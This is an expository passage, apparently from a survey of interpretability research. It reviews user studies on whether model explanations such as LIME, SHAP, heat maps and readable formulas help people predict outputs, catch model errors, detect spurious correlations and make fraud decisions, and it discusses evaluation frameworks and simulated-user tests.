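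Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for census records. Explanations clearly improved accuracy in only two cases. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20), and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual simulation by 9.53 points (roughly 1 to 18).

Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so about one would probably have looked significant even if no explanation worked. No participant studied the examples twice without explanations, so practice could account for part of the gains. But the experiment was too small to rule out benefits in the other comparisons. For example, LIME's estimated effect on reviews was 1 point, with an interval from about −9 to +11.

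In one of the failures, the explanation did not address the question students were asked. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". Students had to say whether the output would change when that word was replaced with "teary" and two other changes were made. Anchor had identified a word that was enough to produce the original output, but students could not tell from this what would happen without it. The model's output became negative, and only 7 of 13 responses, across all the methods, were correct.

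### Noticing the model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested models that people could read directly. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the predictions were almost always the same in every version, so differences in people's answers came from how the model was presented.

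In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's outputs. But when they estimated apartment prices themselves, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature version. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula had the information to notice this, but their own estimates were closer to the inflated price than those of people who had not seen the formula. The reported statistics imply a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied. In a second experiment, with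 750 people and lower prices, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had been distracting people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message moved people's estimates further from the inflated price, again by about a third of a standard deviation. Among participants who saw the message, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

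These results count against the view that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models. The formula was completely faithful, and people understood it well enough to predict its outputs, but seeing it made them slightly worse at correcting an obvious mistake. A warning about the apartment did help, and a developer could provide one for an opaque model too.

### Why prediction tests and ratings can mislead

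Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, with real decisions. According to *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), the study found that how well people predicted a model with the help of explanations did not predict how much those explanations helped them with an actual task. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict it either.

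The two tests can disagree because they have different right answers. In a forward simulation, the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. In a diagnosis, it is whatever is true of the patient. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 X-rays, and a hospital is choosing between two invented explanations:

- Explanation P makes the output obvious. Doctors predict all 100 outputs correctly, but when they diagnose patients they simply follow the classifier, so they are right 80 times.
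- Explanation Q is often vague, and doctors predict only 70 outputs correctly. But for 15 of the classifier's 20 mistakes, it reveals an absurd reason, such as the scanner mark. The doctors overrule those outputs and follow the rest, so they are right 95 times.

P would score 30 points higher than Q in a forward simulation, although Q leads to 15 more correct diagnoses. A test using only the classifier's mistakes would come closer to the right ranking.

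Ratings have a different weakness. People can judge whether an explanation is clear and seems reasonable, but they often don't know whether it led them to the right answer. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so ratings may have been unrelated to accuracy. Students gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions.

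### Deciding with the model's help

Several researchers had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020, led by a different Bansal) found that in these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping, even after they had seen its explanations. The table gives three of the paper's examples.

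| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |

When an AI is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can improve their accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI more often. But if accuracy were the only goal, it would be better to let the AI decide without them. A person adds something only if they can correct some of the AI's mistakes, so that the two together do better than either alone.

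Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their studies, 1,626 people, about 100 per condition, judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. On the review tasks, the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so people could not earn it by always copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

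People judging beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. When the words supporting the AI's answer were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. The difference wasn't significant, and a true gain of more than about 1 point is unlikely given the reported figures. Explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other two tasks either.

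Showing the model's confidence was therefore a strong simple baseline. It takes little extra work because most classifiers already produce a confidence score, though Bansal and colleagues had to adjust theirs to match how often the model was right. If the only comparison had been with people working alone, the explanations would have seemed to cause an improvement that the AI's answer and confidence could provide without them.

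The averages hide a more serious effect. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, in which people follow advice that they should reject. It can be almost invisible in an overall score. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 2 points on the 84% of cases where the AI is right, and lowers it by 10 points on the other 16%. The net effect is

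0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08 points

People would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, but an evaluator would see no change. In medicine, the missed mistakes could be the ones the hospital kept a doctor involved to catch.

People didn't over-rely on the AI in every task. When the AI was wrong about book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors may have made them wary of the AI.

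The researchers also tried to design an explanation that would keep people from relying on the AI too much. When the AI was confident, it explained only its preferred answer, but when it was unsure, it also gave the case for the alternative. People did follow the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. To benefit from doubting the AI, they also had to work out the right answer. In the beer review task, 70% of people who saw phrases highlighted by an expert said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but their decisions were not significantly better.

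### Finding faults nobody has mentioned

An explanation might still help a developer find a fault in a model before anyone uses it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who receives a classifier for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

They created faults of this kind by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the fault, they added the same signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as flawed if it then placed more than 85% of these images in the affected class, and as sound if it did so with fewer than 10% for each signal.

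Heat maps generally highlighted a visible tag in images that had one. But they also tended to highlight the tag for models that ignored it, so an engineer could have rejected a good model. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background. If the engineer looked only at images without the tag, the maps did not clearly show that anything was wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to assess classifiers of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The first, SmoothGrad, produces a heat map by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image.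 The second, concept activation, measures how much an output depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The third uses influence functions to rank training examples. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
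| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the possible signals and used concept activation rejected the flawed model. But explanations had some effect on people who hadn't been told about the signals. Their median rating of the flawed model was a neutral 3, compared with 4 among people who saw only predictions. Those who used SmoothGrad or concept activation also rated the flawed model lower than the sound one. These lower ratings might prompt a careful team to investigate, but a neutral rating would be a poor safeguard if nobody did.

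The radiology department already suspects a scanner mark, so it could define the mark as a concept and test for it, although swapping the mark between images would be more direct. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a calculated score for comparing types of explanation when the signal is unknown, and concludes that some types may be effective. A good score would suggest that the explanations contain useful information, but an engineer would still have to notice and understand it.

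Data scientists can miss faults even when the evidence is in front of them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly went wrong in their work. They then built six such problems into a task based on census data and gave it to 11 other data scientists. Each had a tutorial and used either SHAP to explain a complex model or a generalised additive model, which is interpretable by design because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

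On average, the participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today. Only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. To plant another problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model associated that age with a high income. Four people noticed this, but another saw the spike in the chart and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

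The results show that people trusted the tools too easily. The participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and some said they trusted the tools because they were popular or publicly available. The results don't show that the tools were useless, because nobody did the task without one.

A survey of 197 data scientists tested how closely they examined the explanations. Some saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less likely to say it was ready for use. Few people in any group mentioned suspicions about the model or data, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP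 and found the task less demanding. However, the tools explained different models, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the charts.

### A realistic test with fraud analysts

Experiments with professionals doing their normal work are closest to what Doshi-Velez and Kim called application-grounded evaluation. They are rare, and Amarasinghe and colleagues found serious problems in the designs of those that existed. In one, by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with a system that included SHAP explanations than without the system. Nobody used the system without the explanations, so its predictions alone might account for the whole improvement.

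Jesus and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in a study of fraud detection at an online retailer. Three professional analysts reviewed real transactions. They saw either the data alone, the data and a model's risk score, or the data, the score and an explanation of the score from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. The researchers attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explanations. But they had selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent, and they counted every mistake equally.

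Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same retailer and analysts, using transactions the analysts had not seen. They restored the actual fraud rate of 15% among transactions the retailer sent for review. Analysts could now pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they did in their normal work. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. Two new conditions used random and irrelevant explanations as controls, since an improvement from random explanations could not come from their content.

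The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money, which they called percent dollar regret:

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue possible with perfect decisions

Blocking a legitimate order worth *v* dollars costs (β + δλ)*v*. Here β is the chance of losing the sale, λ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of this order, and δ is the chance of losing that business. Approving a fraudulent order costs α*v*, where α covers the goods, the fees and longer-term effects such as attracting more fraud. The possible revenue is the sum of (1 + λ)*v* over all legitimate orders.

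An invented example shows that the more accurate of two analysts can have the higher regret. Let β be 0.5 and α be 1.5, and ignore future business by setting λ to 0. Each analyst reviews 100 orders, of which the legitimate ones are worth $10,000 in total. The first makes one mistake, approving a fraudulent order for $1,000, which costs $1,500, a regret of 15%. The second blocks five legitimate orders worth $100 each, which costs $250, a regret of 2.5%. The first analyst is more accurate, at 99% against 95%, but the retailer would much prefer the second.

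The rate of fraud can also change whether an explanation seems to help. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so that they catch an extra 10% of the fraudulent orders but wrongly block an extra 5% of the legitimate ones:

- With 50 fraudulent orders in 100, they catch 5 more and wrongly block 2.5 more, a net gain of 2.5 correct decisions.
- With 15 fraudulent orders in 100, they catch 1.5 more and wrongly block 4.25 more, a net loss of 2.75.

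With the more realistic design, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the analysts made better decisions with any of the three methods than without explanations. The study involved only a few analysts at one company, so the methods might still help elsewhere. But it undermines the earlier positive result, because it involved the same company, task and analysts.

### Where explanations have helped

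Practitioners have a more favourable view than these experiments might suggest. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1% said explanation methods had helped their project significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately. Their most common aims included understanding patterns in data and debugging models. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found the methods useful may have been more willing to respond. Kaur and colleagues' results also call for caution, because their participants felt confident while missing most of the problems.

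Still, the survey covers uses that most of the experiments didn't test. A developer with weeks to investigate a model can check a misleading explanation and discard it, whereas a participant judging 50 reviews has seconds for each. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the formula that the model gave too much weight to bathrooms, and used this to design the apartment whose price it would get badly wrong. The formula helped them find a weakness in the model, even though it distracted people who were estimating prices.

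Explanations can also teach people about the subject itself. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted new chess concepts from a model and found that human players could learn them. The players didn't have to decide whether to accept the model's advice on each move, so over-reliance was less of a concern.

### Poor presentation or untrained users?

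Developers of explanation methods might attribute disappointing results to bad displays or inexperienced users, and there is evidence for this. A short warning removed the disadvantage of seeing the apartment formula, and asking people for their own estimate first may have done the same. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine learning practitioners who tried a new explanation tool on a practical task. Most used it successfully, although they struggled with some of the statistical ideas behind it. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need well-designed tutorials.

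But several of the experiments had already addressed the simplest versions of this objection. Hase and Bansal trained their students and excluded those who failed a test of their understanding of the method. Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists a tutorial, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Bansal and colleagues included explanations written or selected by an expert, which were no more effective than showing the AI's confidence. The fraud analysts were professionals doing a familiar job.

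The possibility that longer training would help is harder to rule out. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent an average of 13 minutes on the review tasks, and Kaur and colleagues' survey took about 44 minutes. A radiologist who used the same heat maps every day and later learned which diagnoses had been correct might discover when to trust the maps. These experiments don't show whether that would happen or whether the radiologist would just get more used to agreeing with the classifier.

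A better display can help only if the explanation contains information that would improve the decision. Researchers can check for this information by having an algorithm use the explanation in place of a person, or by calculating how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from it. If the information is there, poor results with people are a reason to improve the display or the users' training. The developer would then have to test the improved version with users, because testing the method alone would not show whether people could use it.

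## How does the diagnostic framework tie a method to a user's question?

The hospital needs to know whether its staff can use a particular heat map to tell if a classifier relies on a scanner mark. Chen and colleagues built their framework around questions as narrow as this one. They compare interpretability methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone, and a heart-rate monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm. Each is useful for a well-defined problem, though neither lets the doctor broadly "understand" a patient's health. Likewise, Chen and colleagues call a method a diagnostic only after tests have shown that it gives a specific, useful insight for a defined target use case. Until then, they call it a potential diagnostic.

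Critics had complained that interpretability methods provide only "facts" or "summary statistics" about a model. Chen and colleagues accept this description and ask when such facts are useful. Statisticians get similar facts from error bars and tests for outliers, and they have fairly clear guidelines about when to apply these tools, which interpretability methods mostly lack.

### The map and its missing links

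Chen and colleagues drew a map with the goals of methods at the top and the goals of users at the bottom. Each of the four families of methods has a local version, about one input, and a global version, about the whole model or a defined group of inputs. This gives eight technical objectives.

| Family | Local question | Global question |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How did each feature affect this output? | Which features matter most to the model overall? |
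| Counterfactual explanation | What low-cost change to this input would give the desired output? | What single change would do this for a whole group of inputs? |
| Approximation | What simple formula matches the model near this input? | What simple formula or set of rules matches the model on as many inputs as possible? |
| Training-example importance | Which training examples influenced this output? | Which training examples influenced the model as a whole? |

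The bottom of the diagram lists broad goals such as debugging, trust, scientific discovery, and advising people on how to get a better decision. Users and researchers are supposed to divide each goal into target use cases. Chen and colleagues drew a cloud between the two halves of the diagram because researchers had established very few links between objectives and use cases.

Chen and colleagues give three examples of questions and the methods that might help answer them. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on one object to detect another could try local feature attribution. A bank that wants to advise a refused applicant could try local counterfactual explanations. A biologist who has grouped cells by gene activity could try global counterfactual explanations to check whether the groups match known cell types. These explanations would show what change in gene activity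 separates one group from another.

These matches are plausible, but a link belongs on the map only after someone has shown that the method helps. A refused applicant can receive a counterfactual explanation that amounts to advice to earn less, as in the credit model that Cheon and colleagues studied. With enough links, users could look up methods for their problem, and researchers could look up problems that their method might solve.

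### From "debugging" to one question

Chen and colleagues show how to tie a method to a user's question through the example of an imaginary data scientist who wants to debug a classifier that detects objects in photographs. The data scientist first defines the problem, then selects methods, and finally evaluates them.

To define the problem, the data scientist and an interpretability researcher discuss the available data, how the model was built, and what expertise they would need to judge the results. Chen and colleagues call this the consumer-researcher handshake. The goal narrows in stages:

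1. Debug the model.
2. Detect spurious correlations, as opposed to, for example, bad behaviour on rare inputs.
3. Detect correlations between objects in the image.
4. Detect reliance on an object that often appears together with the target object.

The data scientist worries that the classifier detects a tennis racket by relying on the person holding it. A classifier could also make the opposite mistake and treat one object as a sign that another is absent. Chen and colleagues consider this a separate use case, because objects that rarely appear together provide few images for checking whether one affects how the classifier detects the other. A method that passes a test for the racket problem would therefore need another test before anyone used it to find the opposite mistake.

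### Choosing what to test

Before choosing an interpretability method, a team should show that ordinary diagnostics aren't enough. Chen and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that showing people a model's confidence helped them about as much as explanations did.

An obvious check for the racket problem is to compare the classifier's accuracy on photographs with and without people. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) did this in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* for a real classifier trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The classifier detected 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was also in the picture, but only 41.2% when nobody was. This is good reason to suspect that it relies on the person, but the two sets of photographs probably differ in other ways too. For instance, rackets without players might be smaller or half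 hidden in a bag. The team still needs a way to separate the effect of the person from these other differences.

If earlier studies have linked a method to a similar use case, the team can start with that method. Otherwise it has to reason from the technical objectives. In the example, the team rejects local approximation because a simple formula is unlikely to stay accurate as individual pixels vary, or to mean much to people. It chooses feature attribution, hoping that a picture of the important regions will show whether the classifier relies on the person in the image.

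The two candidates are Grad-CAM and a new method that finds the patches that must change for the output to switch from "tennis racket" to "no tennis racket", and displays them as a heat map. The new method treats a counterfactual explanation as a feature attribution, so the team is assuming that the patches that change most are also the most important. That could be wrong if the classifier reports a racket only when it detects both a racket and a person. Changing the racket alone would then switch the output, and the map may leave the person blank.

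### Testing with a planted fault

The team first checks that each method meets its own technical objective. It then runs what Chen and colleagues call a simulation evaluation, which tests the explanations on a version of the real task where the answer is known. The team creates some sets of training images in which two objects usually appear together and others in which they don't, trains classifiers on these sets, and checks which classifiers have learned to rely on the wrong object. It then scores each explanation by how much it highlights that object and measures how well the scores distinguish the flawed classifiers from the sound ones.

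It is essential to test classifiers that ignore a planted tag as well as those that rely on it, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight the tag even when the classifier ignores it. They scored how similar each map was to an ideal map of the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Plain-gradient maps of their dog photographs averaged 0.71 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for classifiers that ignored it. A researcher who had tested only the classifiers that relied on the tag might have concluded that the method worked.

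Finally, data scientists use the explanations to judge which classifiers rely on the wrong object. The team already knows which ones do, so it can score the data scientists' answers. It also checks whether methods that did well on the proxy metrics helped people more. If so, the team has some justification for using those metrics to screen methods for the same use case later.

Running both tests can also help explain a failure. If neither people nor the scores can separate flawed classifiers from sound ones, the problem may be the method rather than the display, although a poor scoring rule could produce the same result.

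### What happened with the tennis racket

The three-step example was hypothetical, but Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar investigated the racket problem in practice. Their method, SPIRE, takes photographs that contain both a racket and a person, covers the person with a grey box without hiding the racket, and records how often the classifier changes its answer. The answer changed 63% of the time.

In one photograph, the classifier no longer detected the racket when the researchers removed the person, but it still reported one when they removed the racket instead. The saliency map gave the impression that the classifier wasn't relying on the person, so someone using only the map could have missed this.

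Plumb and colleagues then searched for similar problems among about 2,700 pairs of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training images. They found 29 pairs for which hiding one object changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. The grey boxes probably didn't cause these changes, because covering an object changed the answer only 10% of the time on average.

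Some of these problems would have been hard to predict from the training data. The classifier relied on people to detect toothbrushes, although people appeared in 54% of the photographs with toothbrushes and 54% of the collection as a whole. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues created correlations between 13 pairs of objects. For 5 of the pairs, even a very strong correlation did little or no harm to the classifier's accuracy on balanced data, so the classifier had apparently not learned to rely on the wrong object. Researchers who plant a fault therefore have to check that the model has learned it.

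SPIRE also tries to repair the classifier by adding altered images to its training data. Suppose that, of 200 images, 90 contain both a racket and a person, 90 contain neither, 10 contain only a racket and 10 contain only a person. From the images with both, SPIRE makes 40 copies without the person and 40 without the racket. From the images with neither, it makes 40 copies with an added racket and 40 with an added person. Each of the four groups now has 90 images, so seeing a person no longer helps the classifier predict a racket. The grey boxes don't help either, because half of the copies with a box contain a racket.

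For the 29 pairs, the repair had a small effect. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Average precision rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on data weighted so that the other object was no longer informative, and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original test data.

The repair worked much better on a classifier that distinguished runways from streets and had learned to rely on aeroplanes. It raised the classifier's average precision on the reweighted data from 48.9 to 83.2 and lowered it on the original data from 95.0 to 92.8. Plumb and colleagues note that a repair isn't always worthwhile, for example if the developer is certain that the classifier will only be used on images like those in its training data.

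SPIRE supports Krishnan's argument that people can often reach their goal without an interpretation of the model. Once the data scientist's question was narrow enough, covering the people in the images answered it more directly than a heat map could. Chen and colleagues would probably count this as a success, since they want the question to determine the tool. Plumb and colleagues argue that a single figure, such as 63%, is also easy for a user to judge, but their experiments measured the classifiers, not how well people used it.

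The direct approach also has a practical drawback, because someone must know where the objects are in each image. COCO includes hand-drawn outlines of its objects. For photographs of skin lesions, Plumb and colleagues used a simple procedure that grouped parts of the images by colour to locate the bright stickers that a classifier was relying on. It found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99% of its detections were correct. A hospital might be able to locate its scanner marks in a similar way.

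### Replacing the user with an algorithm

To score the explanations in the racket example, an expert has to decide in advance what a useful explanation looks like. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, removed this requirement with SimEvals, a form of simulated-user evaluation. For each type of explanation, they train an algorithm on the information a participant would see and the correct answers to the questions the participant would face, then test it on new examples. If the algorithm does much better with one type, that type contains more information useful for the task.

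They tried this on three tasks and compared the results with people's results. The first task was Hase and Bansal's test, in which students predicted the outputs of a model trained on census records.

In the second task, people saw the height, length and price of imaginary furniture and had to say whether making an item longer would raise its price. Each item's price came from a different model, so neither people nor the algorithm could succeed by memorising one pricing rule.

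The third task used the false ages that Kaur and colleagues had planted in census data. People looked at charts describing a series of models and said whether each model had this kind of problem.

For the furniture and data-error tasks, Chen, Johnson and colleagues recruited 80 people online per task, 20 for each type of explanation. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The table compares their accuracy with the algorithm's when it had the most data, which was 1,000 training examples or, for the data-error task, 1,000 data points per question. "Additive model" means a generalised additive model.

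| Task | Information provided | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | Additive model | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | Additive model | 100% | 64% |
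| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Model's output only | 67% | 41% |

When an explanation gave the algorithm a large advantage, it generally helped people too, but the algorithm's accuracy was a poor predictor of people's accuracy. With LIME, the algorithm answered almost every furniture question correctly, while people averaged 69% because only some of them worked out how to use the scores. Small differences in the algorithm's accuracy also didn't reliably predict which explanation would help people more. On the furniture task, the algorithm did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people who saw SHAP values did slightly, though not significantly, worse than those who saw no explanation.

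The simulation also helped the researchers design the experiment. When the algorithm was given SHAP values for only one data point per question, it detected the data error 63% of the time. The rate rose to 84% with 10 points and was almost perfect with 100. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore showed people charts that combined 1,000 explanations. If they had shown one at a time, they might have blamed SHAP for a failure caused by too little information.

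Testing a simple baseline in this way can make a user study unnecessary. In another experiment, the task was to detect that someone had trained a dog-breed classifier on randomly labelled photographs. An algorithm given each photograph and the classifier's output was right more than 95% of the time, but only 50–65% of the time when given heat maps instead of the output. Earlier research had found that people also relied on the output for this task.

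In a pilot study, the instructions said that a positive importance score meant that a measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, which is the same mistake as reading a SHAP value as a coefficient. The simulation could not have revealed this problem because its algorithm did not use the instructions. In the final study, the researchers gave a shorter description and let people learn from the feedback.

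Tests with simulated users also don't show whether an explanation is faithful. If an explanation encoded the right answer, the algorithm simulating the user could learn the code and score perfectly. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend also checking faithfulness and stability. They warn, too, that an algorithm may benefit from details that would overwhelm a person. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI (2022)*, a survey of user studies, recommends simulation as a cheap way to choose which explanations to test, but concludes that it can't yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases affect people's decisions.

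### Simulating the fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the fraud-detection study by Amarasinghe and colleagues to test simulated users on real work. For each type of explanation, they trained the simulated users on 1,000 transactions and tested them on the 500 that the analysts had reviewed with that type. For the condition without explanations, they had to use other transactions from the study.

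Simulated users who saw only the fraud model's score had a regret of 9.7%, meaning they lost that share of possible revenue through wrong decisions. With explanations, regret was 7.1% for TreeInterpreter, 8.1% for SHAP and 10.3% for LIME. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the result matched the original study, in which explanations hadn't clearly helped the analysts either.

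Martin and colleagues consider this initial evidence that simulations can help researchers choose explanations before a user study. The evidence is weak, because a test too insensitive to detect any difference would also have matched the analysts' results. The 90% confidence interval for the score alone ran from 4.7% to 12.7%, so the explanations could have contained useful information that the simulation missed. A more convincing test would use a real task where some explanations are known to help people and others aren't.

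The simulated users also predicted the analysts' decisions on individual transactions no better than the fraud model's own score did. This fits the method's purpose, which is to measure the information in an explanation rather than imitate a person's reasoning. But it means a retailer couldn't use the simulation to find out which transactions its analysts would get wrong.

Martin and colleagues then used the simulation to explore showing analysts only the model's score and the six features in the explanation, instead of all 112 features of a transaction. Analysts might work faster this way. Without the other features, the simulated users' regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter, from 7.1% to 7.2%, but rose with LIME from 10.3% to 15.2%. This is a reason to leave LIME out of any trial of the new design. Only a study with analysts could show whether the design saves time, and interviews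 suggested that analysts might find it unnatural, since they considered all the features somewhat important when a transaction was legitimate.

### Too many use cases?

These studies add a few links between methods and use cases. LIME can help people predict how a model's output will respond to a change, and SHAP and additive models can help them detect one kind of data error. Each link took a separate experiment, and the number of possible use cases is enormous. Testing 10 methods on 30 use cases, with 20 people per combination, would take 6,000 participants.

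Chen and colleagues propose reusing evidence wherever possible. A team can start with methods that worked on a similar problem and screen them with proxy metrics that earlier studies have linked to success. Simulated users can narrow the choice further. If they left two methods per use case, the number of participants needed would fall from 6,000 to 1,200. Somebody would still have to define all 30 use cases and prepare examples with known answers, which might take longer than recruiting the participants.

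Evidence from one problem can be reused for another only if the results transfer, and the findings so far are mixed. LIME was the best method for the furniture task, but on the data-error task people who used it did no better than chance. It also had the highest estimated regret in the fraud study. SPIRE was far more successful at repairing the runway classifier than the classifier for everyday objects. These differences support Chen and colleagues' view that success on one task doesn't establish a method's general value. They also make it harder to tell which problems are similar enough to share a result, and the framework has no rule for deciding this.

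### Are planted faults too easy?

A planted fault gives researchers a known answer, but a method that finds it might miss a more complicated fault in a real model. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested this by controlling how complicated a classifier's reasoning was. They made small black images with combinations of a letter, a large box and a small box, and trained networks to follow particular rules. A simple rule was to answer yes whenever the large box was present. A more complex rule was to use the large box if the small box was present, and the letter otherwise. They tested every combination of objects to confirm that the network had learned the intended rule.

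The researchers counted a heat map as successful if more than half of its total highlighting fell on the objects that mattered. Most methods passed this threshold on average for simple rules, but most fell below it for complex ones. Integrated gradients was one of the best methods, but it highlighted almost every object in the image whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the map. Scores fell further when the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

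Kim and colleagues describe performance on their simple images as roughly "an optimistic upper bound" on performance in more complicated real settings. On that view, failing a planted test is strong evidence against a method, but passing one only justifies a harder test. Similarly, LIME's success in the furniture experiment may not extend to a loan application with dozens of fields. The experiment used only two measurements per item because people in the pilot studies had struggled with three or more.

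### Problems nobody has thought of

The data scientist in the racket example already suspected that people were the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that also depend on the user having a suspicion. To check whether a classifier relies on a visible tag, they advise computing heat maps on images that contain the tag, for the class associated with it, so a developer who hasn't thought of the tag doesn't know which images to choose.

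SPIRE partly avoids this difficulty by searching thousands of pairs of objects automatically, so nobody had to suspect beforehand that the classifier used people to detect toothbrushes. But the search covers only the kinds of object that someone has outlined, so it would miss a scanner mark that nobody had outlined.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied methods that search more broadly for blindspots, which are groups of images that share a recognisable feature and on which a classifier does much worse than usual. They used artificial images to train classifiers with known blindspots, then measured how well each method found those blindspots. The results depended on how many blindspots a classifier had and on which features defined them. Further experiments with real photographs from COCO supported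 these findings.

Finding an unknown fault can therefore be its own target use case. Researchers can test a method for this use by planting a fault and checking whether a person or algorithm can find it without being told what it is. Such a test covers only the kinds of fault that researchers think to plant, and a search can find only faults that affect the available data. If the hospital's classifier relies on the mark of a portable scanner, it may miss pneumonia in patients whose X-rays lack the mark. The hospital could discover this blindspot only if its test data included enough of those patients.

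## How else can a method be tied to a decision or a testable claim?

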